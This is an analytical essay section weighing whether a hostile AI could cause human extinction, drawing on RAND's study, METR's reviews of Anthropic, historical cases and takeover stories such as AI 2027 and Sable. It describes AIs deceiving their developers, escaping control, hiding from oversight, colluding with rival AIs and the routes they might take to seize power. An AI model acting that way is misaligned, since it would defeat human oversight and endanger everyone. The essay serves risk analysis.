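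Defenders of the scenario point out that bacteria are already microscopic machines that copy themselves, so the laws of physics allow such machines, and an AI could start from biology instead of diamond. This is a good argument that self-copying machines can exist, but it does not show that they could do everything in Yudkowsky's story. An AI that started from biology would also face the same trouble with materials and practical skill as the people in the Active Site trial.

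Yudkowsky replies that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but that this objection has become less common since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes in 2020. People are clearly bad at judging which problems are too hard to compute. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Nobody has comparable data on building with diamond, so an AI would have to do the experiments itself or find a way to avoid them.

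Yudkowsky offers diamond machines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so if they turn out to be impossible, he can say it would use something else. That is fair, but if he gives that reply whenever an example runs into trouble, the examples add nothing to the case, and all the confidence has to come from the general argument that a smarter mind would find a way. titotal's investigation should certainly lower the estimate for this route. It should also lower it a little for other routes that need a secret programme of experiments, because such a programme looks hard to carry out.

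### Supply chains, laws and robots

Xing credits law and control of supply chains for the rarity of chemical weapons, whose blueprints are public. But very few people want to build such weapons, which would also keep them rare. If, for example, only ten people who could follow a design ever tried to, and the barriers had a 90% chance of stopping each of them, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none would succeed. So the rarity of chemical weapons doesn't show that the barriers would stop a determined attacker almost every time.

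If we assume the AI is hostile, a lack of motive no longer protects us, and only the practical barriers to causing extinction remain. Some of these would be weaker against an AI than against people. The threat of prison would do little to deter software, though it might still deter anyone the AI tried to recruit. Other barriers would remain more effective. A supplier that checks its customers can turn away an AI's front company, and greater intelligence doesn't make a controlled material less scarce.

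Nuclear weapons have barriers of their own. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that somebody had to bring in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, on a USB drive. (Of course, somebody did bring it in. The gap made the attack depend on a person, but it didn't prevent it.)

Soares answers that an AI with an automated biology laboratory, or with robots that build power stations, factories and more robots, wouldn't have to take anything from people. Soares fears that people would "silently cross the point of no return", after which the machines could keep themselves running without us.

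This scenario would remove most of Xing's barriers, but only after a lot of construction. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes about 17 doublings, which would take about 17 years if the robot population doubled every year, or 17 months if it doubled every month. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic, because no robots yet build one another without people. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his schedule for selling Optimus, the robot that Soares has in mind.

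A robot economy would also be easy to notice, because people would have to build the early factories and would do so openly, for profit. It is therefore a poor example of a plan nobody could foresee. It is still a serious answer to Xing, because the physical barriers are features of today's economy and companies have good commercial reasons to remove some of them. An automated laboratory, for example, removes the need for the manual skill that so many novices lacked.

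### How long limited capability lasts

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out in February, before AISI's agents invented false identities and covered their tracks in public. Those agents failed, so the conclusion probably still held in July, but by a smaller margin.

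Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but admits that they might have more than the company believes. A security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't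 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A reason like that protects people only until the models improve, and they are improving faster than they used to. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after spending 11 weeks reviewing the company's data and interviewing its staff. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead.

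If AI's limited capability would have kept people safe for another four years at the old pace of progress, it would keep them safe for about two years at the new pace, or between 1.4 and 2.7 years given METR's range. But nobody knows whether the starting figure should be one year, four or twenty.

The benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Running a secret laboratory or keeping a conspiracy going for months is very different from such tasks, so limited capability might protect people for longer than one would expect from the scores. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models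 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed-up, so outsiders can't easily check how fast the protection is weakening. The protection also has to be checked again for every new model. The October review covered models that existed in July, and Anthropic had trained two more by the time it appeared.

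## Historical cases of surprise, conquest and failed destruction

Experiments with AI go back only a few years and include no catastrophe, so both sides also argue from history. People who expect there to be hidden routes to extinction cite dangers that experts overlooked and small forces that brought down empires. Sceptics cite well-funded attempts at mass killing that failed and a century of predicted apocalypses that did not happen.

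### A danger that biologists overlooked

The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they liked the idea of making mirror bacteria. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was there, as saying that everybody thought it was cool. The group included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

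In December 2024, Glass and 37 other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had long hoped to do. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also doubted that anyone could deploy countermeasures widely enough to stop the spread.

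Most of the 38 were sceptical at first. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, and a magazine article did so again in 2010, but biologists didn't take it seriously while mirror cells seemed remote. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into it in 2019. Three years later he took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none did. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the hypothesis.

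People found this danger by combining existing facts, without any new experiment. The facts were spread among chemists, builders of synthetic cells and immunologists, who knew little of one another's work. An AI that had read all three literatures should be good at combining facts in this way.

Shortly before the warning came out, Esvelt tested whether AI could have anticipated it (*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, 2025). He asked 12 biologists who hadn't heard of the danger to predict what would happen if somebody released a mirror version of a common bacterium. The ten who used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a leading model at the time, averaged about 28 out of 100, and the two who had only web search averaged about 43. But when Esvelt questioned the model himself, trying not to give anything away, it scored 80. A smaller model scored 5.

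One of the groups had only two people, so the comparison between 28 and 43 means very little. The jump from 28 to 80 is more interesting because it suggests that the model could follow the reasoning once someone knew what to ask, though Esvelt admits he may have leaked hints. Models have also improved enormously since 2024, so the test is poor evidence of what they would miss now.

### What remains in dispute

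It is still uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would be so dangerous, and whether anyone could make one soon. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, calls the creation of a mirror organism "well beyond the reach of present-day science". Ting Zhu's group at Westlake University in China took nearly four years to make a single mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A cell has hundreds to thousands of components, many of them uncharacterised.

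Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, told Scientific American that building mirror bacteria doesn't depend on breakthroughs that might never happen, and that she could list the steps (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Two of her co-authors wrote in Think Global Health that they expected someone could do it within 10 to 30 years. Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten that time considerably, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

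Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled competition between mirror and ordinary bacteria and concluded that mirror bacteria would face severe limits in a broad range of conditions. In *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (2026), Agashe, Binder and colleagues reply that many of these models give both kinds of bacteria the same death rate. When the models include a predator that attacks only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade.

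Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 10% an hour, and viruses and predators kill 9% of them. Mirror bacteria that grow by only 4% an hour, but lose only 1%, would still increase faster. Poor nutrition therefore might not stop mirror bacteria from spreading, although the real rates would differ from place to place.

Esvelt and Relman helped write the reply, so they are defending their own warning. Zhu makes mirror-image molecules for a living and opposes restrictions on that research. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the organism. Jonathan Jones, another of the 38, told Hunt (2024), in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life*, that he considered the risk of something bad happening low but the consequences "really awful". Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, puts the risk at "about position 382" on his list of threats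 to humanity.

Funders and governments acted anyway. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, and on 20 July the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The policy generally doesn't restrict purely computational research. Eleven days later, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) set out a plan to stop anyone in the world from creating it. There is still no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions don't apply to privately funded work.

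A funding ban works on scientists who want grants, but it would do little to deter a hostile AI. The warning's other proposals, such as monitoring who buys the ingredients, would do more to hinder it.

If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, a route to extinction went unnoticed in published facts while the people best placed to see it were planning to build the organism. That is good evidence that other such routes exist. But people found this one without AI, probably at least a decade before anyone could use it. The route is also far from easy to follow, since making even the first mirror bacterium would be extremely expensive.

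### What the bomb-makers got right and wrong

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this wouldn't happen.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first bombs exploded. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had too little experimental support.

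*Probing the Improbable* cites a mistake about lithium made by the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. When the United States tested the bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the yield was two and a half times the designers' best forecast of about 6 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

Castle Bravo shows how easily experts can leave out a reaction, but the physicists of 1945 were not simply lucky to be right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Teller and his colleagues needed only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so a missed reaction would have spoiled their conclusion only if it was big enough to close the gap. A missed reaction was more likely to spoil a prediction of a bomb's yield, because the designers had to include every reaction that mattered.

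A sceptic who wanted to rule out hidden routes would need a similar limit, one that holds even if the details are wrong. The physicists could find one because Teller had named a particular mechanism, and they knew which quantities to compare. Nobody knows which quantities to compare for a plan that no one has described. Such a limit might well be possible for a particular route, such as a self-copying machine that needs a certain amount of energy.

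Experts can also dismiss something that does work. In 1945, Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, assured Truman that the atomic bomb would never work, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had once been a physics and chemistry teacher at the US Naval Academy, and Nielsen quotes him to show how badly a technological leap can surprise people who ought to know better. Unlike Yudkowsky's 10th-century observer, who couldn't tell from the plans what an air conditioner would do, Leahy knew what the bomb was supposed to do and still didn't believe it would work.

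Leahy's expertise was in conventional explosives, though, and the physicists who built the bomb expected it to work. Ernest Rutherford is a better example of an expert misjudging what is possible. In a 1933 speech, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

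So a leading expert in the right field can miss something that a rival sees within weeks. This supports the claim that an AI could discover what experts have ruled out, but it is only one case. Such cases are also overrepresented, because people quote experts who were wrong, such as Leahy and Rutherford, more often than the many physicists who correctly said that perpetual motion machines wouldn't work.

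### A few hundred men against an empire

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each with millions of people, are the usual example of a small force defeating a vast one. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later founded the AI Futures Project, used them to argue against the view that taking over the world requires first having more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168, according to Kokotajlo.

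But neither did it with those soldiers alone. According to Kokotajlo, about 1,000 Spaniards with 16 cannons and 13 boats fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. The Spanish made up only about 0.5% to 1.2% of their own side. Many of the native warriors came from Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering a revolt against the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled the whole region.

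Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed many people on every side, including the new Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. Steel swords, armour and horses gave the Spanish a great advantage in close fighting.

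Historians have objected to treating these conquests as the triumph of brilliant commanders. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that Cortés and Pizarro mostly followed methods that Spaniards had already used in the Caribbean, including seizing local rulers and recruiting allies. He attributes much of their success to disease, steel and divisions among the native peoples. Many of the surviving accounts also come from conquistadors who wanted rewards from the king and so had reason to exaggerate their own part. The Tlaxcalans saw the war as a fight against an old enemy, with the Spaniards as useful allies.

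Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, partly counters the point about disease, because he seized major ports around the Indian Ocean, where smallpox was already established. But seizing ports is a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire, so the case is weaker evidence of what a small force can do.

An AI could try what Cortés did by offering one human faction help against another, supplying better weapons, and turning on its allies afterwards. The Spanish conquests show that an attacker who starts out weak can still win by using other people's armies. They are poor evidence of how much an attacker would gain from greater intelligence, because the Spanish were no cleverer than the Aztecs or the Incas. Their advantages were better weapons, experience of earlier conquests, and immunity to the diseases they brought.

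Other expeditions with similar advantages failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men, only four of whom eventually reached Mexico. Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian and has proved nothing about AI, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books hadn't changed his overall opinion.

The conquests also didn't end in extinction. The native population fell catastrophically over the following century, but millions of people speak Nahuatl and Quechua today. The Aztecs and Incas permanently lost control over their own future, so the conquests are better examples of the loss of control Christiano fears than of the extinction Soares fears.

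### A cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987, had far more modern means than Cortés. Nielsen writes that it had gained more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including many educated young people, some with scientific expertise. The cult predicted that a nuclear war between Japan and the United States would destroy most of humanity but spare its members. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders decided to bring about the apocalypse themselves. They set up programmes to make chemical and biological weapons, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

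The historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in the cult's possession to kill over four million people. Yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens in total. The worst, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 14 people and injured thousands. Four million is the number of lethal doses, and an attacker would have to deliver each dose to a different person.

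Aum strongly supports Xing's point that knowing how to make a weapon is the easy part. The cult had money, trained staff, years to prepare and ample motive, yet it came nowhere near its goal. Much of the difficulty of mass killing is practical, and it remains even when a scientist is in charge.

In June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police first suspected a man who lived nearby, and the cult was still free to attack the subway nearly nine months later. If Aum failed mainly because its weapons worked badly, rather than because anyone caught it in time, a more skilful attacker might have killed many more people. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence". Aum had many members to carry out its plans. A hostile AI would presumably have better plans, but it would still need someone or something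 to carry them out.

### A century of predicted apocalypses

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the First World War. Before then, the nearest equivalent was a worry among intellectuals that Britain's coal would run out. Since then, people have expected industrial war, nuclear weapons, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, but it has survived. The article suggests that people may want predictions of apocalypse more often than real apocalypses happen, but it also says that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

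Some early warnings closely resemble the argument for hidden routes. In 1932, the mining writer T. A. Rickard warned that weapons would destroy civilisation, without saying which weapon would do it. He was extrapolating from the trend towards more destructive weapons. That trend continued, and thirteen years later the atomic bomb was far more destructive than any weapon he could have known, but civilisation has survived so far.

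A record like this is not good evidence that people overestimate the danger, because survivors can only ever see failed predictions of extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider argument for the same effect.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each hear ten warnings of extinction. If each warning has a 1% chance of coming true, about 904 planets survive all ten. If each has a 30% chance, only about 28 do. In either case, historians on every surviving planet find that all ten warnings were false. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence. If they can, the record favours the 1% risk over the 30% risk by about 32 to 1, but otherwise it favours neither.

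Most of the warnings in Palladium's history, however, were about disasters that would have left survivors, such as famine, exhausted resources and the collapse of civilisation. If eight of the ten warnings were of this kind, their failure would favour the lower risk by about 16 to 1 (0.99^8 ÷ 0.7^8), even if the other two were ignored. So survivorship weakens the sceptics' record but doesn't cancel it. This figure assumes that people are as reliable about extinction as they are about lesser disasters, which nobody can check.

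A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, a historian in 2080 could list the warning as a false alarm without knowing whether the moratorium had saved anyone. Palladium credits the fear of another great war with the treaty that limited the major powers' warships after 1918. It is hard to say whether the treaty prevented anything, since a second great war came anyway.

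Either side of the debate can choose historical cases that support its view. Someone who starts with Cortés and Rutherford will conclude that small forces beat large ones and that experts don't know what is possible, while someone who starts with Narváez and Aum Shinrikyo will conclude that ambitious plans fail in practice. All four cases are famous because something extreme happened, so they are poor guides to what usually happens.

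A fairer method would be to choose the category before looking at the results, for example every European expedition of fewer than a thousand men in the 16th century, or every group that has tried to kill people on a vast scale. Such a count would probably favour the sceptics on whether an AI could carry out a plan for extinction, because most small forces that attack large ones presumably lose. But it would cover only people fighting people, so anyone who expects superintelligence to be far more capable than Cortés could accept the whole count and still expect the AI to win.

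## Studies of specific extinction scenarios

No one has fought a war against an AI, so some researchers study hypothetical ones. They mostly start from known dangers, which lets experts check each step of a plan and identify where it would fail.

### RAND's three routes

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. As he recounts in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he then worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove it. They defined extinction as the death of every person, not the collapse of civilisation. The team worked out what an AI would have to do to cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and published its report, *On the Extinction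 Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. An AI might start a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in the decision, if it deceived the people who decide, or if it took control of the weapons itself. The team thinks strict safeguards prevent this "at present", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). But their finding would hold even if the safeguards failed. An AI that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads still couldn't target everybody, and the fallout couldn't cover all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

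That is true of today's arsenals but could change. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who studies nuclear weapons, told a panel that a country could apparently build an arsenal capable of causing extinction "if it really wanted to", The Debrief reports. An AI that had already taken over a large country could presumably build one too.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though a single disease would be unlikely to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 5,000 survivors would mean killing all but one person in 1.7 million. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated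 themselves when they heard what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they couldn't determine whether extinction was likely this way, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since survivors could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat" that might refute their own hypothesis, but says an AI's role in it is unclear.

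It is hard to see how anyone could keep such a project secret. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying chemical, and other researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Those releases had gone on for several years by then, and an AI could keep its gas out of atmospheric measurements by storing it and releasing it all at once. But it would have to store roughly 20,000 times that yearly amount, which would take factories, raw materials and tanks on the same scale.

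The team judged that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that goal and could gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer nevertheless thinks developers could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

If we grant that the AI is hostile, it meets the first requirement, the intent to kill us. The last requirement, that it keep running without people, is hard to meet in a pandemic, because the power stations would probably stop long before the AI had found every survivor. It seems to matter less for greenhouse gases, which would go on heating the planet after the AI's computers had failed. An AI whose only goal was to kill us could accept that failure, but one that wanted us out of the way for some other purpose couldn't.

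The team mostly assessed each threat by itself, but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several. A pathogen wouldn't have to be as lethal if something else killed the survivors, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Assessing the threats separately therefore probably makes extinction look a little harder than it would be.

A RAND team that doubted AI could cause human extinction looked for ways it might, and found one route that is physically possible and another that the team could not rule out. People identified both routes without AI, so neither is beyond what humans can think of. Nearly all of RAND's doubt is about whether the routes could be carried out.

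The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these three fields. That is correct, and no study of known routes can set an upper limit on the risk from unknown ones. If someone puts the risk at 10%, and four of those ten points come from the routes RAND studied, proof that all three are impossible would still leave about 6%. RAND's list of requirements is more informative, because if nearly every route needs control of physical systems, secrecy and a way to do without human maintainers, then evidence that these are hard to get also counts against plans nobody has described, although most of that evidence would not apply to a recipe for ruin.

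The Observatory also objects that those who seize power seldom kill all their new subjects. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and nine million Dutch surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked over killing everyone. A commenter complained that this moves the goalposts, since RAND asked only about extinction, but the Observatory is right that a takeover would make extinction much easier. Its example is less convincing. The bombers belonged to an army that was already in the country, and an AI would have to get an army from somewhere. (The Dutch also got their country back five years later, with the help of foreign armies. Nobody would come to rescue the whole world.)

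### Two stories of a takeover

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a takeover almost month by month. An American company automates its own AI research, and each system helps to build a better one. Then the staff find evidence that the latest, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. A committee votes narrowly to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and the successor is so useful and so persuasive that officials give it more and more authority. It comes to a secret understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and the two governments sign a treaty that their AIs have arranged. Robot factories multiply. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and drones hunt down the survivors. (In a second ending, the committee slows down and people survive.)

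The story depends little on the weapon, its most memorable part, because by 2030 the AI runs the factories and the armed forces and could try another weapon if one failed. It depends much more on the vote and what follows, when people hand power to a system after seeing evidence that it lies to them. This happens openly, in a familiar kind of arms race that moves very fast, with an AI adviser that is better at politics than the politicians.

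In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes that scenario's ending. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling infected people immediately could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system could cut what remains by a third. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. Where nobody is immune, someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop measles spreading, though a tenfold cut would not. He doubts that a biological weapon could spread round the world undetected if laboratories also sequenced viruses in real time.

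These would be good defences while people still ran them. In *AI 2027*, however, the AI has been running nearly everything for some time when it attacks, so it would presumably be monitoring the sensors too. Buterin's objection is much stronger against an AI that tried the same attack before people had handed over control.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company leaves its new model, Sable, to work overnight on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable finds a way to keep its aims through the rest of its training, and later gets a copy of itself out of the company's control. It acquires money and computers and influences people, most of whom don't know what they are dealing with. It then causes a pandemic that leaves survivors with cancer, so people give AI more computing power to look for treatments and use robots to replace lost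 workers. Eventually Sable becomes far more intelligent and invents microscopic machines, and humanity dies as Sable uses up the planet.

Most of Sable's early steps are things that human criminals already do, but Sable does them faster and in more places at once. The scenario depends mainly on Sable staying hidden while it builds up its strength, because for much of the story people could still stop it if they knew. The record of detecting AI incidents is mixed. AISI noticed its agents' attacks within three days, but Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

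The microscopic machines are a fully hidden route, since nobody knows how to build them. But they appear after people have come to depend on Sable. Without the machines, the story could still end, more slowly, in a permanent loss of control and perhaps in extinction.

### What detail does to a probability

Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, even though it can never make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Some estimated the probability of a break, and others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break occurs in every case where both events occur.

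A story with 12 steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about a 7% chance of happening in full. *AI 2027* has many more steps than that. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say on the project's website that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in an engaging style.

The 7% is the chance of the exact story in *AI 2027*, so critics are mistaken if they treat it as the chance of an AI takeover. An AI that failed at one step might have another way to get the same result. The chance of a takeover depends on the few steps the AI can't do without. In *AI 2027*, these might be gaining enough control, avoiding being stopped by a rival AI, and learning to run its infrastructure without people. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 34%. At 30% each, it is under 3%. Both sets of numbers are logically consistent.

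Sceptics also rely on scenarios with several steps. For people to notice the AI and switch it off, somebody has to notice, the right people have to believe them, enough of those people have to agree on what to do, and the switch has to reach every copy. If each step has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed 41% of the time.

Some details also make readers reject the whole argument. In his Nintil essay on AI risk, José Luis Ricón quotes a forum user's complaint that nanotechnology is a "burdensome detail" and needlessly science-fictional. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, rejects the argument for this reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He also thinks they help AI companies recruit.

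### Defeat by ordinary means

On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues from the number of AIs that could run at once, without assuming any unknown science. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has just trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training takes 10^30 operations and each copy uses 10^14 a second, the computers could run roughly 320 million copies for a year (about 32 million seconds). If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, there would be about three million. Karnofsky thinks a hostile population of several hundred million could make money, recruit human allies and set up computers where people couldn't get at them.

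In 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagined a superintelligence loose on the internet that thinks much faster than people and can copy itself, but can't improve itself or invent fundamentally new technology. It has to follow a plan people can understand. It makes money, pays people to do things, stops rival superintelligences from existing, gathers power until it can take control, automates the infrastructure it needs, and then kills everyone. Mowshowitz thinks people would obviously lose.

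The people who answered his Twitter polls were less sure. About 34% thought the AI would probably succeed, and 49% thought it wouldn't. The step they doubted most was stopping rival superintelligences. About a third didn't expect people to die out even if the AI had taken over the world and still wanted them dead, which suggests that some voters had rejected the premise. Such polls are a poor measure of public opinion, but they are useful for seeing which steps people doubt.

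Ricón concedes more to the sceptics than either of them does. He assumes that no remaining discovery would radically empower an AI, and that it can persuade people no better than the most skilled human con artist. He asks readers to picture a company the size of Google whose staff can share thoughts, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal. He argues that such a company could pose an existential risk, given enough time. In one of his sketches, the AI sets up a company under a false identity and hires an assistant to appear in person for a reclusive founder. The company then builds robots until its factory can run itself.

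Ricón also rejects the strong form of uncontainability. People in the 10th century lacked the physics behind an air conditioner, but we roughly know the laws of nature, so he thinks we could foresee most of an AI's high-level steps. He makes an exception for software, where attackers once took over phones by building a working computer out of an old image format. He expects more surprises of that sort.

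Copies are useful to an AI only if it has computers to run them on. Ricón points out that GPT-3, a model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. An escaped AI would therefore depend on large data centres, and good security at a handful of companies would do much to contain it. Reviewers of his draft replied that developers can compress models, and that an AI might take over part of a data centre without its owner noticing. Karnofsky's millions of copies are similarly restricted because they start out on computers that belong to somebody else. They are dangerous if they are all hostile and the owner doesn't know it.

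The AI would also need some way to do physical work. Ricón accepts that without nanotechnology it must either get people to cooperate or manufacture a decent number of general-purpose robots, and he isn't sure that anyone can develop good robots without trial and error. The Active Site trial suggests that novices would make poor laboratory helpers, although an AI with money could hire more skilled people. In RAND's scenario for a biological attack, people likewise oversee the attack and carry it out.

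Mowshowitz admits that if the modern world is as vulnerable as he believes, it is odd that people don't exploit its weaknesses more. He suggests that they lack skill, have limited time and find it hard to coordinate, all of which would be less of a problem for an AI. But he doubts that these limits explain everything, and whatever else protects us from ambitious people might also give some protection against an ambitious AI.

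The copies would have to work together, and AISI's exercise gave a small sign that they can, when later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left. Rival AIs look like the greater obstacle, because people with powerful AIs on their side wouldn't have to match the hostile one unaided. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal at humanity's expense. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* instead imagines several superhuman AIs competing, beginning with a four-way race in 2027. Competition would make a quiet build-up harder, because each AI would have reasons to expose the others, but it wouldn't necessarily save people, since none of the rivals would have to care what happens to them.

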